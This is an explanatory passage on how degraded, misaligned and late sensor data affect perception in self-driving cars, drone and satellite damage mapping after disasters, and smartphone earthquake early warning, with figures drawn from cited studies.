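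Radio waves also bounce off guard rails and tunnel walls. Suppose a car is 40 metres ahead and part of its echo returns off a guard rail along a 44-metre path. The wave has travelled 84 metres in all, so the radar reports a second car at half that distance, 42 metres away, in the direction of the rail. The real echo is usually still in the data, so the software has to determine which of the two cars exists.

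Interference from other cars' radars can also create false targets, or raise the background noise until it hides a weak echo such as a pedestrian's. The hidden echo is lost from that measurement, though the next one may be free of interference. Radars have built-in filters against interference, and Possenti and colleagues list filter failure as a separate fault.

Car radars often sit behind the bumper, which hides dirt and bad repairs. Stowe and colleagues imitated these with blacktop, spruce needles, epoxy, and body filler on aluminium mesh. The effects differed widely between radars. The mesh, which had holes of 3 to 4 millimetres, disturbed 24-gigahertz radars (wavelength 12.5 millimetres) more than 77-gigahertz ones. In one series of tests, the thickest layer of filler led to more detections than the thinner ones. The researchers suspect that it blocked weak, distracting echoes and let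 the strong ones from the car through.

Bad weather can also affect cars with radar. In track tests with five vehicles, the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Field Test of Automated Vehicles in Adverse Weather* (2022) found that rain and ice affected systems with both radar and cameras, though less consistently than a system with cameras alone.

### Satellite positioning

A satellite receiver calculates its position from the travel times of radio signals. It needs signals from at least four satellites, three for its coordinates and one to correct its own clock. Tunnels and tall buildings block the signals. When fewer than four reach the receiver, it can't calculate its position, and the car has to estimate it from wheel speed and motion sensors. The error in this estimate grows until the signals return.

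A reflected signal is harder to deal with. Suppose that a building hides a satellite from a car, but the signal still reaches the car by reflecting off a wall 10 metres away on the other side of the street. If the satellite is 45 degrees above the horizon, the detour adds about 14 metres, and the receiver overestimates the distance to the satellite by that amount. The error in the car's position depends on the other satellites, but even a quarter of that distance is about the width of a lane. The receiver can sometimes correct the error if it has signals from additional satellites and one signal is inconsistent with the rest.

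Stowe and colleagues could rely on positions accurate to about 10 centimetres on their test track, where the receivers had a clear view of the sky and used a correction signal. In a narrow street, the software may receive a position that looks just as exact but is several metres off, so a stored map puts the kerb or the stop line in the wrong place. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Sensor Degradation Detection Algorithm for Automated Driving Systems* describes possible consequences of degraded sensor information, such as a car leaving the road or stopping suddenly in the middle of a junction.

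### Misaligned, missing and frozen data

To combine data from its sensors, a car needs the exact position and orientation of each one. Heat and vibration can shift a sensor slowly, and a knock or a repair can shift it suddenly. If a camera turns by half a degree, objects 50 metres away move by 44 centimetres relative to the lidar data. That is about the width of a pedestrian, so the lidar points from a pedestrian at that distance fall on empty road in the image. Each sensor's data are still good on their own, so software can correct the shift once it has calculated the angle. Possenti and colleagues consider slow drift particularly insidious, because the car keeps working while the mismatch between its sensors grows.

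A dropped camera frame cannot be recovered, but losing a single frame often does little harm. At 12 frames per second, one missing frame leaves a sixth of a second between images. A car at 50 kilometres an hour moves 2.3 metres in that time, so the next frame still shows most of the same scene. Lidar data travel in small packets, and a lost packet leaves a sector of the scan empty.

A frozen camera is more dangerous than one that has stopped sending images. Software can notice within a fraction of a second that images have stopped arriving, but a frozen camera may send its last image again and again, each time with a new time stamp. The detector then keeps finding a pedestrian on the kerb after she has stepped into the road. Each image is sharp and well lit and would pass an inspection on its own, so software can find the fault only by comparing images. Because of noise, two real exposures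 practically never match in every pixel, so an exact repeat is a strong sign of a frozen camera.

### Why partial degradation is harder to notice

Software can detect a camera that sends only black images without knowing anything about the street, but it often can't detect partial degradation this way. A pale image may come from a dirty lens or from a concrete wall on a dull day, and a lidar scan with too few points may come from a scratched sensor window or an empty road. A defect may also affect only part of the data. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion* that a water droplet spoils a small patch of the image and a blockage can empty one wedge of a lidar scan, while the rest stays useful. Such defects may hardly change an average over the whole image or scan.

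Averages can even be misleading. In many of the radar tests by Stowe and colleagues, the treated plates raised the average strength of the echoes, possibly because the weakest echoes no longer got through. A check based on average strength would have rated those radars as healthier than before.

*DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) tested a model that rates a camera's health from video. Aher took ten clean clips and added 12 kinds of degradation at five severities each. The model's ratings correlated well with severity for underexposure (0.77) and motion blur (0.73), but hardly at all for poor focus (0.12) or JPEG compression (0.09), and the correlation for sensor noise was slightly negative. This was a first baseline on ten short scenes, and a better model could probably do more. But the failures are plausible, since a slightly noisy or unfocused image of a street still looks like an ordinary street.

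Stowe and colleagues also put the radar plates on three production cars, left the cameras clear, and drove at about 40 kilometres an hour towards a soft dummy car. Two of the cars warned the driver and braked with every plate. The third neither warned nor braked with 6 of the 14 plates tested on it. When the researchers later fitted the thickest layer of steel-filled epoxy to that car, it took about 15 minutes and three test runs to report an error. One of the two cars that always braked never reported a fault. It may have missed the defect, or the defect may have been too small to affect it.

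## What goes wrong with the data in disaster response?

After a disaster, the camera may be on a drone over a flooded county while the model runs on a computer in another state, so someone has to transfer the images before the model can start. In the drone surveys after Hurricanes Debby and Helene in 2024, this transfer caused the longest delays and the worst loss of detail.

### From the drone to the model

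*Challenges and Research Directions* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) divides the drone survey into six steps, from the flight and the stitched orthomosaic to the damage labels and the files for emergency managers. State and local agencies decided where to fly without planning for the model, and the researchers used whatever images reached them. The researchers also ran the model on photographs taken from a crewed aircraft over Pennsylvania, where the remains of Debby had caused floods. The last column of the table assumes a 20-megabit-per-second link, which would be a good speed for a mobile or satellite uplink in a disaster area.

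| Flight | Ground per pixel | Data sent | Time at 20 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branford, Florida (Debby) | 4.51 cm | 14.10 GB | 94 minutes |
| Tioga County, Pennsylvania (Debby, crewed aircraft) | 9–11 cm | 456 GB | 51 hours |
| Mayo, Florida (Helene) | 1.65 cm | 7.01 GB | 47 minutes |
| Dekle Beach, Florida (Helene) | 25.3 cm | 0.015 GB | 6 seconds |

For Branford, the calculation is 14.10 × 8 = 112.8 gigabits, or 112,800 megabits, and 112,800 / 20 = 5,640 seconds. The model itself needed only about 18 minutes for the 415 buildings from all three Florida flights. (The 415 apparently include 46 at Dekle Beach whose labels the researchers withheld, so emergency managers probably received labels for about 370.)

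Each time, about a day passed between the news that images existed and when the researchers could use them. For Branford, that works out to an average speed of only 1.3 megabits per second. Much of the day was probably spent waiting, because the crews relied on Starlink satellites and on FirstNet, AT&T's network for emergency services, and other operational needs took priority. During the Helene response, somebody carried one orthomosaic to the emergency managers by hand, and the researchers could not run the model on it until the crews had left. In Pennsylvania, the bottleneck was on the receiving end because the researchers had to download the files through a web browser.

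Larger responses produce far more data. Manzini and colleagues report that drone teams at recent disasters produced 47 to 369 gigabytes a day. Sending 369 gigabytes at 20 megabits per second takes 41 hours, so the backlog would grow every day.

Uploads can be slow even when the network is undamaged. In May 2026, drone teams in Florida and Missouri rehearsed the whole process with the mobile network intact. Manzini, Johnson and colleagues estimate in *Key Findings for Small UAS for Post-Disaster Damage Assessment* (2026) that uploads still took about an hour, although they did not record exact times. The model took 3.5 minutes on average.

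Delivering the labels also caused a delay. After Debby, the researchers delivered them mainly as map files that require special software. Only one specialist at the emergency operations centre could use these files, and that person was soon overloaded. For Helene, the researchers added spreadsheets and PDF files with street addresses.

### Shrunken images and shifted outlines

The crew had shrunk the Dekle Beach image, which made it small enough to send in seconds. At 25.3 centimetres per pixel, it was about twice as coarse as the coarsest image in the dataset used to develop the model (12.7 centimetres). After the crew had gone home, the researchers received the full-resolution image and ran the model again. The labels changed for 38 of the 46 buildings (82.6%).

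They used the same site to test a second problem, building outlines that do not line up with the buildings. They corrected the 46 outlines by hand and ran the model with both versions. The labels differed for 18 of the 46 buildings (39.1%). In an example from Pennsylvania, six of seven labels changed.

Such shifts are normal in drone images. *Non-Uniform Spatial Alignment Errors in sUAS Imagery From Wide-Area Disasters* (2024) measured them for 21,619 outlines in 51 orthomosaics and found an average of 82 pixels, or about 2.5 metres at a typical 3 centimetres per pixel. The average overlap between the shifted and the correct outline was 0.65. The part of a shifted outline that misses the house can cover a lawn or a neighbour's roof, and the software counts those pixels towards the house's label.

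The shifts also vary within one image. In the satellite dataset xBD, all the outlines for a disaster could be moved by the same distance. In a drone orthomosaic, outlines at one end of a street may need to move north while those at the other end need to move east, so somebody has to correct them in small groups. At Dekle Beach, aligning the outlines of 46 buildings took 13 separate adjustments. A larger town would need many more, and emergency managers would have to wait for them.

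### A changed label is not a measured error

The 82.6% and 39.1% figures measure only how often two runs of the model disagreed. They are not error rates, because nobody had compared either run with the actual state of the houses.

If two labels for one house differ, at least one is wrong. The two runs at different resolutions therefore contain at least 38 errors between them, so at least one run mislabelled 19 or more of the 46 buildings. The detailed image was very probably the better input, but the comparison alone does not prove it.

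A large disagreement can also come with only a small loss of accuracy. Suppose that, of the 18 labels that changed with the outlines, 7 went from right to wrong, 5 from wrong to right, and 6 from one wrong class to another. The model would then label only two fewer buildings correctly, or 4% of the total.

In their account of the system's development, however, Manzini and colleagues write that misalignment "degraded model performance by at least 39.1%". The Dekle Beach comparison does not support this, and a test in the same paper that used known labels suggests a much smaller effect. The best model's macro F1 fell from 0.554 with corrected outlines to 0.524 with uncorrected ones, a relative loss of about 5%. None of the eight trained models lost more than 0.033.

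Dekle Beach may have been worse than the average in that test, and a 5% loss can still mean wrong labels for many houses. But the 39.1% should count as a measure of how unstable the labels were, which is itself a serious problem for anyone deciding whether to send a crew to a particular address.

### Roads, shadows and a rehearsal

Misalignment seems to do more harm when the model assesses road damage, because a road is narrow. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (Manzini, Perali and colleagues, 2025) compared 657 kilometres of road lines from OpenStreetMap, a public map, with drone images. About 59 kilometres, or 9%, lay outside a strip 7.2 metres wide, the width of a two-lane road, so a model following those lines would assess the verge instead of the road. In the paper's tests, the average loss from misaligned lines was again only about 5 to 6%, but the models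 were poor even with corrected lines, when the best scored 0.331 out of 1.

In the 2026 rehearsal, the road model marked 35.3% of the road length as damaged, when about 5% would have been right. In one orthomosaic it marked nearly 80% as totally damaged. Manzini and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to misaligned lines, then to shadows, dark tar and trees, and they consider the model unready for use.

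They are much more positive about the building model, which labelled 83.4% of the buildings correctly without any correction of the outlines. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because there had been no disaster and only 31 of the 320 buildings had any damage. A model that labelled every building as undamaged might have been right for as many as 90%. The result does suggest that the model can handle ordinary misalignment when most houses are intact. Several of its mistakes came from long shadows in images taken early or late in the day, which crews can avoid by flying around noon if the response allows it. Another mistake occurred where the stored map had a single outline for a large apartment complex.

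Errors in the two directions have different consequences. In conversations after Debby and Helene, emergency workers told the researchers that they checked roads marked as damaged right away and mostly ignored roads marked as clear. A false alarm therefore costs a check, but a missed washout may stay unnoticed until a lorry reaches it. (If a third of all roads are marked as damaged, though, people will probably stop checking.)

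### Cloud over the satellite image

Satellites avoid much of the transmission problem because they send their images straight to ground stations outside the disaster area. They can also cover a whole city in one pass. Their most obvious weakness is cloud, which stops human analysts as well as models. Cioppa and colleagues note that experts still make most maps for Copernicus, the European Union's emergency mapping service, by looking at the images.

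The day after the March 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, a satellite photographed Mandalay just after sunrise, but clouds covered the city. O'Brien (2025) reports in *Microsoft’s AI-assisted damage assessment is playing a pivotal role* that the clouds moved and another satellite delivered usable pictures a few hours later. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab then built a model specifically for Mandalay. It classed 515 buildings as 80–100% damaged and another 1,524 as 20–80% damaged. Microsoft warned that people on the ground would have to verify the results.

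Cloud caused a delay of hours in this case, and of days after Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston in 2017. According to *ALTIS* (2026), a system for estimating flood damage, cloud covered more than 90% of the surrounding county for the first 72 hours after landfall, and ordinary satellite images were unusable for five days around the peak of the flood.

Cloud can also hide only part of a town. After Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on October 28, 2025, the same Microsoft laboratory mapped the damage with HASTE, a platform that trains a small model on a single new image after an analyst labels parts of it. *HASTE* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) reports that cloud hid 65,000 of 110,000 buildings around Black River and 17,000 of 61,000 around Montego Bay. The map marked these buildings as unknown, which is far better than marking them as intact.

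The totals are harder to interpret. For Black River, the laboratory estimated 31,000 damaged buildings, or 62% of those larger than 50 square metres. That implies about 50,000 buildings above that size, but only 45,000 buildings of any size were free of cloud, so the estimate appears to include buildings that no satellite image showed. This is reasonable if the damage under the cloud resembled the damage elsewhere. The damage may have differed, however, because cloud and wind both follow the structure of a storm.

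Other damage estimates for Jamaica differ. Direct Relief's *Using Technology to Measure Power Outages, Critical Infrastructure Damage After Hurricane Melissa* (2025) gave an early estimate, also from Microsoft's AI, that up to 76% of buildings in the storm-hit areas were damaged. The laboratory's later report gives 49% for Montego Bay. The areas and definitions differ, so the early estimate was not necessarily wrong, but a relief organisation planning deliveries in the first week would have had little basis for choosing between them.

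### Oblique views and rubble outside the lines

A satellite is rarely directly above a town when it is needed, so it often takes pictures at an angle. Each roof then appears displaced from the base of its building by the building's height multiplied by the tangent of the angle from the vertical. At 25 degrees, the roof of a 10-metre building moves by 4.7 metres, or about 9 pixels if each pixel covers half a metre. The roof of a 30-metre building moves by 14 metres, which may place it over the outline of a neighbouring building. Shifting the whole image by a single distance cannot correct both roofs. The building also hides the ground behind it, where there may be rubble.

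A building can appear to change between two images taken from different angles, even if nothing has happened to it. After Cyclone Gezani hit Toamasina in Madagascar in 2026, the Microsoft laboratory assessed parts of the city in February and again in late March, using images from two companies. It classed 55% of the larger buildings as damaged in the first assessment and 43% in the second, which covered a smaller area. Many buildings classed as damaged in February were classed as undamaged in March. Some people had surely repaired their roofs in those six weeks, but Robinson and colleagues cannot separate repairs from changes in visibility and disagreement between the two models.

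The HASTE map for Black River found an estimated 96% of the damaged buildings it could assess. This estimate is based on a sample of buildings that people labelled by eye from the imagery. The test therefore measures how well the model agrees with a person viewing the buildings from above, and neither the model nor a person can detect a flooded ground floor under an intact roof that way.

An outside test with ground data was much less favourable. Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025), in *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage*, examined damage maps of Turkey after the earthquakes of February 2023, including one from the Microsoft laboratory. Robinson and colleagues report that their own map correctly left 94% of the undamaged health facilities unmarked but identified only 43% of the damaged ones. One reason is that the software counted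 damage only inside the stored building outlines. These were accurate before the buildings collapsed, but a collapsing building throws much of its rubble outside its outline.

### Radar through the cloud

A radar satellite sends out microwaves and records the echoes. Floods are the easiest to map with radar because smooth water reflects the microwaves away from the satellite, so a flooded field looks dark in the image. *ALTIS* reports that during Harvey, radar images were available within 36 hours of the flood's peak, when the ordinary images were still useless. UN-SPIDER, the United Nations programme for the use of space technology in disasters, also mapped Melissa's floods in southern Jamaica from radar images taken shortly after landfall.

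Damaged buildings are harder to identify because a broken roof has no such simple signature. Software usually has to compare radar echoes from before and after the event to find where they changed. The best evidence that this works comes from Turkey. *Earthquake damage mapped more comprehensively and accurately by radar satellites* (2025) compared radar maps with maps from detailed ordinary images, using a very large set of ground observations. The radar maps had an F1 score of 0.47, and the maps from ordinary images had scores of 0.24, 0.23 and 0.15. Within ten days, radar had covered the whole affected area, while the detailed images had covered only 5.4% of it.

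This result is surprising because the radar images had a lower resolution, and it calls for some caution because the researchers were testing radar maps they had made themselves. Even so, it suggests that radar is more than an emergency substitute for cloudy days. An F1 of 0.47 is still low. A map would get that score if, for example, it found 47% of the damaged buildings and 47% of the buildings it flagged were actually damaged.

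The radar company ICEYE counted about 191,000 damaged buildings across Jamaica after Hurricane Melissa. The count covers the whole island despite cloud cover, but it is the company's own figure and comes without an error rate.

### Two labels for the same house

Nearly all scores for damage models depend on labels that people made from aerial images. *Now you see it, Now you don't* (Manzini, Tripathi et al., 2025) tested how much these labels depend on the type of image. It used 15,814 buildings hit by Hurricanes Ian, Michael and Harvey that people had already labelled for damage from drone images. Other annotators labelled the same buildings from satellite images, using the same scale and without seeing the drone images. The satellite images were taken between five days before and two days after the drone flights.

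The satellite and drone labels differed for 29.02% of the buildings, the lowest of several estimates. Most buildings appeared in more than one satellite image, and for this estimate the researchers picked a satellite label that matched the drone label whenever there was one. The labels differed for 32% of the buildings when they used the satellite image closest in time to the drone flight, and for 36% when they made the choice least favourable to agreement.

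Where the satellite and drone labels differed, the satellite labels usually showed less damage. They contained over 20% more undamaged buildings than the drone labels. Of the buildings with minor damage in the drone labels, more were labelled undamaged in the satellite set than were labelled as having minor damage. The number of destroyed buildings was almost the same in both sets. The likely reason is resolution. A 30-centimetre-wide hole in a roof fills a single pixel in a high-resolution satellite image and about 100 pixels in a drone image at 3 centimetres per pixel, while a destroyed house is easy to recognise in either.

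To check whether the annotators were inconsistent, the researchers compared the labels for different satellite images of the same building, which differed in only 7.4% of pairs. However, a committee had reviewed all the satellite labels of each building side by side and changed 23.9% of them, which probably made them more alike. The drone labels had gone through a separate review. The review procedure may therefore explain some of the gap between 7.4% and 29%, but it is unlikely to explain all of it.

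The audit cannot establish which labels are right, because it had no ground inspections. Drone images contain more detail, but they too can miss water damage inside a house. After Hurricane Laura in 2020, people in Lake Charles, Louisiana, relied on drone images instead of inspections. According to a US National Academies report cited by Manzini and colleagues, wrong labels led to the demolition of houses their owners could have repaired.

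A model's test score therefore measures its agreement with one kind of label. A satellite model that reproduced its test labels perfectly would still differ from the drone labels on about three buildings in ten. Likewise, the drone model's 0.554 measures its agreement with people's judgments of drone images, and its score against the actual condition of the buildings could be higher or lower.

Manzini and colleagues go further and question the value of a 10% gain in a model's score, since 10% is less than 29%. That does not quite follow, because a model that is better than its predecessor at finding the damage visible in satellite images is still an improvement. But how much of the gain would help an emergency manager is unknown, and cannot be learned from more tests on the same kind of labels.

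### Reports from the ground

Measurements on the ground could settle many of these questions, but a disaster often destroys the instruments. In July 2021, the flood in Germany's Ahr valley destroyed the river gauge at Altenahr before the water reached its peak. The last reading was just under 6 metres, and later reconstructions put the peak several metres higher. A forecasting model that kept using the last value would have badly underestimated the flood. Gaps of this kind are not random, because a gauge is most likely to fail when the water is highest. A model that learned from the surviving records would therefore have few examples of extreme floods. (Seismic stations, on which earthquake early warning depends, can fail in a similar way when the power goes out.)

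Social media posts can fill some gaps, but they arrive unverified. The same doctored picture of a shark in a flooded street circulated during Hurricane Irene in 2011 and again during Harvey in 2017. A real photograph can be equally misleading if it shows last year's flood or if the only location given is the name of a town. Counts of posts per district are unreliable too, because the worst-hit district may have no electricity or mobile network, and a model could wrongly classify it as safe because few posts come from there.

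Damage reports can be hard to match to buildings even when trained inspectors write them. In earlier work that Manzini and colleagues review, researchers tried to match 909 damage reports from the ground to buildings on a map. They accepted any building within 20 metres of the reported position but found none for 79 reports. Several houses can be within 20 metres on a dense street, so some matches may be with the wrong building. A post that mentions only a street name would be much harder to place.

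Robots can collect data close to the victims, but they work in the same dust and rubble. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) describes a field exercise with 20 simulated casualties, some of them under debris or inside vehicles, in fog, dust and noise. The robots had to assess nine signs per casualty, such as heavy bleeding or open eyes. Their detection software gave an answer for only 55 of the 180 signs (31%), and 25 of those answers were correct. The exercise had no run in clear air, so it is uncertain how much of this poor performance was due to the fog and dust and how much to the detectors themselves.

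## How does late data become wrong data?

Even a sharp, complete image loses quality as it ages. A detector's output can correctly describe the scene at the time the camera took the image but be wrong by the time the car acts on it. Latency is the time between recording the image and the resulting output becoming available.

A car at 100 km/h travels 2.8 metres in 100 milliseconds. If its detector correctly places a stationary lorry 60 metres ahead but takes 100 milliseconds to do it, the lorry is 57.2 metres away by the time the planning software has the result. This error is easy to correct, because the car measures its own speed. Other people's movement is harder to allow for. A cyclist crossing at 20 km/h covers 56 centimetres in the same time, and may also brake or turn.

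The error in an object's position is its speed relative to the car multiplied by the latency. Latency can therefore misplace a cyclist while leaving the parked van beside them almost where it was, whereas fog affects everything at a given distance about equally. Zhou and colleagues describe how the car plans its path from outdated predictions of other road users' movements if new ones miss their deadline. In disaster response, the same problem develops over hours. A road that is clear in a day-old drone image, like those from the 2024 hurricanes, may since have flooded.

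### Scoring an answer when it arrives

Ordinary tests compare a detector's boxes with the true boxes in the same image, however long the computation took. *Towards Streaming Perception* (Li, Wang and Ramanan, 2020) proposed a stricter test. A video runs at 30 images per second while the detector processes as many images as it can. Each time a new image arrives, the test compares the detector's latest finished output with the true boxes in that new image.

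A box goes out of date quickly under this rule. If an object of width *w* has moved sideways by *d*, the overlap between the old box and the true one is (*w* − *d*)/(*w* + *d*), which drops below 0.5 once the object has moved more than a third of its width. A car 4.5 metres long, crossing at 50 km/h, moves that far in 108 milliseconds, and a pedestrian half a metre wide does so in about 120 milliseconds at walking pace. After that, a box that was perfect counts as a false alarm, and the object counts as missed.

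Li and colleagues first tested a very accurate detector that took 700 milliseconds per image on a graphics card of the time. Its average precision was 38.0 out of 100 in the ordinary test but 6.2 in the streaming test. A less accurate detector, working on half-size images, took 78 milliseconds and scored 10.6 in the streaming test, the highest of the three. The fastest took 36 milliseconds but scored only 5.5, because it shrank the images to a fifth of their width and found almost no small objects.

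They also found that a detector can sometimes do better by pausing. Suppose an image arrives every 33 milliseconds and the detector needs 53 to process each one. When it finishes the first image, the second is already 20 milliseconds old. If it starts on the second image immediately, it finishes at 107 milliseconds. If it waits 13 milliseconds for the third image, it finishes at 120. Either result is ready for the comparison at 133 milliseconds, but the one from the third image describes a newer scene.

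*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (Tanaka, Minoda et al., 2025) confirms that latency can reverse a ranking of detectors. The paper compared BEVFusion, which combines cameras and lidar, with TransFusion-L, which uses lidar alone. BEVFusion scored higher on the ordinary test, 68.4 to 64.3, but took 119 milliseconds to TransFusion-L's 80. When the paper scored each result against the estimated scene at the moment the computation finished, BEVFusion fell behind, 49.2 to 53.6. Faster software on the same graphics card cut the times to 20 milliseconds for BEVFusion and 9 for TransFusion-L, and BEVFusion led again, 68.0 to 64.3. A published ranking of detectors may therefore not hold on the computer in a particular car.

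Faster hardware reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Bend the Clock*, Sen, Cottereau and colleagues (2026) studied event cameras, whose pixels report changes in brightness as they happen instead of delivering whole images. On driving data, even perfect boxes scored only 73 out of 100 on the stricter version of mAP when they were 33 milliseconds old. For a real detector, the same delay lowered the score by 0.5 points on the slowest third of objects and 10 points on the fastest third. They then trained a detector to predict where objects would be when its output became available, which recovered about 71% of the overall loss. This works as long as people are already in view and keep moving as they were.

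Latency is much longer for drone video that covers a wide area. According to *Understanding Dynamic Scenes at Gigapixel Scale* (2026), software takes seconds to split each huge image into pieces, search them and link the detections into tracks. The paper therefore also scores the tracks against the scene as it is when the results are available.

Late detections can lower these scores much more than they worsen driving. Tanaka and colleagues gave a planning program perfect detections in simulated traffic and delayed them by half a second. The detection score fell from 100 to 78, but the driving score fell only from 0.928 to 0.898. Placing nearby objects 60 centimetres too far away, with no delay, lowered the driving score further, to 0.858. Most moments in traffic probably leave enough time to react to a late detection, and an average over many of them reveals little about the few that don't.

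### The slowest answers

An average latency can be misleading in the same way. Suppose a detector takes 50 milliseconds for 99 images out of 100 and 500 milliseconds for the other one. The average is only 54.5 milliseconds, but a slow image comes up about every five and a half seconds. Each time, a car at 100 km/h travels 14 metres before it gets a new result.

Yang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Quality at the Tail of Machine Learning Inference*, propose a measure for this, *tail quality*. It is the quality of a model's output if every answer that arrives after a cut-off counts as a failure. For accuracy, it comes to

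Q(θ) = (number of answers that are correct and take no longer than θ) / (number of all answers)

where θ is the cut-off. They ran an image classifier many times on the same images. With no cut-off, it was right for 81.5% of them. With a cut-off of 472 milliseconds, which 99% of answers met, accuracy in the worst run was about 1.7 points lower. With a cut-off of 392 milliseconds, which 90% met, it was about 13 points lower. The model and the images were the same throughout, and only the computing time varied.

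If late answers were as likely to be correct as on-time ones, the average losses would be about 0.8 and 8 points. The worst runs lost more because more of their answers were late. In a car, late answers may well cluster too, at crowded junctions, where there are more objects to process than on an empty road and a quick answer is most needed.

A strict cut-off is a crude model of driving, because a bounding box that arrives a millisecond late is nearly as useful as one that arrives on time. A cut-off fits better when there is a fixed deadline for acting, as with an earthquake warning that has to arrive before the shaking.

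### One object in two places

Latency causes a different error when a car combines sensors, because their data may be of different ages. *Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion Against Temporal Misalignment* (Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues, 2026) lists drifting clocks, irregular sampling, network delays and varying processing times as causes of this mismatch. Suppose the lidar scan is 100 milliseconds older than the camera image. The lidar points from the crossing cyclist then lie 56 centimetres behind her in the image, perhaps on the wall in the background. A model that combines the two may detect two cyclists, place her at the wrong distance, or miss her.

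Correcting for the car's own movement solves only part of this problem. In *AsyncBEV*, Wang, Caesar and colleagues (2026) gave a detector lidar data half a second older than the images. The table shows the detector's mAP out of 100.

| Objects | Lidar on time | Half a second late | Late, corrected for the car's own movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static | 61.0 | 22.8 | 58.6 |
| Moving | 36.8 | 9.0 | 11.9 |

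The correction almost completely restored the score for static objects and hardly helped with moving ones. Song, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Timealign*, explain why a method built for badly mounted sensors also fails here. A turned camera shifts the whole scene according to one rule, but a delay shifts every road user by a different amount. (Wang and colleagues had to create the delay themselves by substituting older scans, because the makers of nuScenes had discarded scenes with bad synchronisation.)

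In *Robust sensor fusion against on-vehicle sensor staleness*, Fan, Zuo and colleagues (2025) at the robotaxi company Zoox examined a 30-minute recording from one of its cars in busy surroundings. Camera or lidar data sometimes arrived one frame, or 100 milliseconds, late. When they tested a detector on images that were always that old, its F1 score fell from 52.8% to 36.6% for cars and from 28.2% to 6.3% for pedestrians. The detector scored 30.1% for pedestrians with no camera data at all, so late images were far worse than none for detecting them.

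Movement alone can hardly explain that last drop, because a pedestrian walks only about 14 centimetres in 100 milliseconds and the software had already corrected for the car's own motion. The detector also received the time difference between the sensors as an input. It may have failed partly because its training data was all synchronised and didn't include such a difference.

Which sensor's delay does more harm seems to depend on the model. Kuhse, Holscher and colleagues (2024) found in *Sync or Sink?* that their detector was moderately tolerant of late images but especially sensitive to late lidar data.

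Even accurate time stamps may not be enough to align data from different sensors. A lidar that rotates ten times a second takes 100 milliseconds to complete a scan, so a single time stamp is wrong for most of its points. In *CATS-V2V* (2025), a dataset recorded with several vehicles, pairing images and scans by time stamp left the same object's positions in the two about 62 pixels apart on average. Accounting for when the laser swept past each object reduced the offset to about 50 pixels, and the rest presumably has other causes.

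*Hardware-triggered Time Synchronization of Roadside Multi-lidar, Multi-camera Measurement System* (Agrawal, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of a distant pedestrian's lidar points that fell on her image dropped from 55.6% to 25.0% when a roadside camera's delay was changed from 30 to 35 milliseconds. The timing change probably did not cause the drop, because a pedestrian walks less than a centimetre in 5 milliseconds. Chance is a likelier explanation, since the researchers recorded each setting in separate scenes and few laser pulses hit a person 30 to 50 metres away.

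### The first seconds of an earthquake

In these examples, the data is complete and then ages. Earthquake early warning also has the opposite problem, because its data starts incomplete and improves with every second of waiting.

An earthquake sends out fast, fairly weak P-waves and slower, more destructive S-waves. A warning system detects the P-waves near the source and tries to alert people before the S-waves reach them. S-waves travel at roughly 3.5 kilometres per second, so they take about 29 seconds to reach a town 100 kilometres away. An alert sent after 8 seconds gives the town about 21 seconds to take cover. Each further second of delay shortens everyone's warning by a second and adds about 3.5 kilometres to the radius within which the alert comes too late.

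An earthquake early warning system has to estimate the magnitude to decide whom to alert, but a large earthquake is still under way when the first data arrive. The break starts at one point and runs along the fault, typically at 2 to 3 kilometres per second. After 7 seconds it may be 20 kilometres long, and it may be impossible to tell yet whether it will stop there or continue for another 300. Seismologists have long debated whether the first seconds of a very large earthquake differ measurably from those of a moderate one. If they don't, an early estimate can only give a minimum magnitude.

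Google's system uses the motion sensors in Android phones. A stationary phone that detects shaking reports it to a server, which combines the reports from many phones. The system sends "BeAware" alerts for light shaking and "TakeAction" alerts, which take over the screen and sound an alarm, for strong shaking. On 6 February 2023, two earthquakes struck southern Türkiye and killed at least 55,000 people.

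| | First earthquake | Second earthquake |
|---|---|---|
| Actual magnitude | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| First estimate | 4.5 (after 7.1 seconds) | 6.1 |
| Highest estimate | 4.9 | 6.3 |
| TakeAction alerts | 469 | 8,158 |
| BeAware alerts | about half a million | just under four million |

Neowin's *Google's Android earthquake alerts missed key warnings in Turkey's deadly quakes* reports the estimates. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, a 4.5 earthquake releases roughly 90,000 times less energy than a 7.8. According to bne IntelliNews' *Google early warning app in 2023 failed to notify 10mn* (2025), ten million people within 159 kilometres could have received a TakeAction alert, with up to 35 seconds to find safety.

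A lack of early data only partly explains this failure. It might explain a low estimate after 7 seconds, but the estimate for the first earthquake never rose above 4.9, even though the ground kept shaking and phones could keep reporting it. Google later ran improved algorithms on the event and found that they would have recognised its severity in time. The Decoder's *Google waited over two years to admit its earthquake alerts failed* quotes the company's analysis in *Science*, which acknowledges "several limitations of the detection algorithms". Google had told the BBC in 2023 that the system worked well.

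The new simulation is encouraging, but the developers already knew the right answer when they improved the algorithms, so later earthquakes are a fairer test. Google reports that the median error of its first magnitude estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 over three years (Stogaitis, 2025, *Android Earthquake Alerts*). As with latency, though, a median is a poor guide to rare extremes, and most earthquakes are far smaller than magnitude 7.8.

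In April 2025, a magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck near Istanbul. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that Android's alert system detected it after 5.3 seconds and alerted over 16 million users, with 99% precision and 90% true positives. This is a good result, but it comes from Google's own evaluation and doesn't show how the system would handle another magnitude 7.8 earthquake. In February 2025, phones in Brazil warned people at night of an earthquake that never happened, and Google switched the system off there.

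An alert can be correct and still come too late. *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports that 36% of the users who gave feedback received the alert before the shaking, 28% during it and 23% afterwards.

### Waiting or acting

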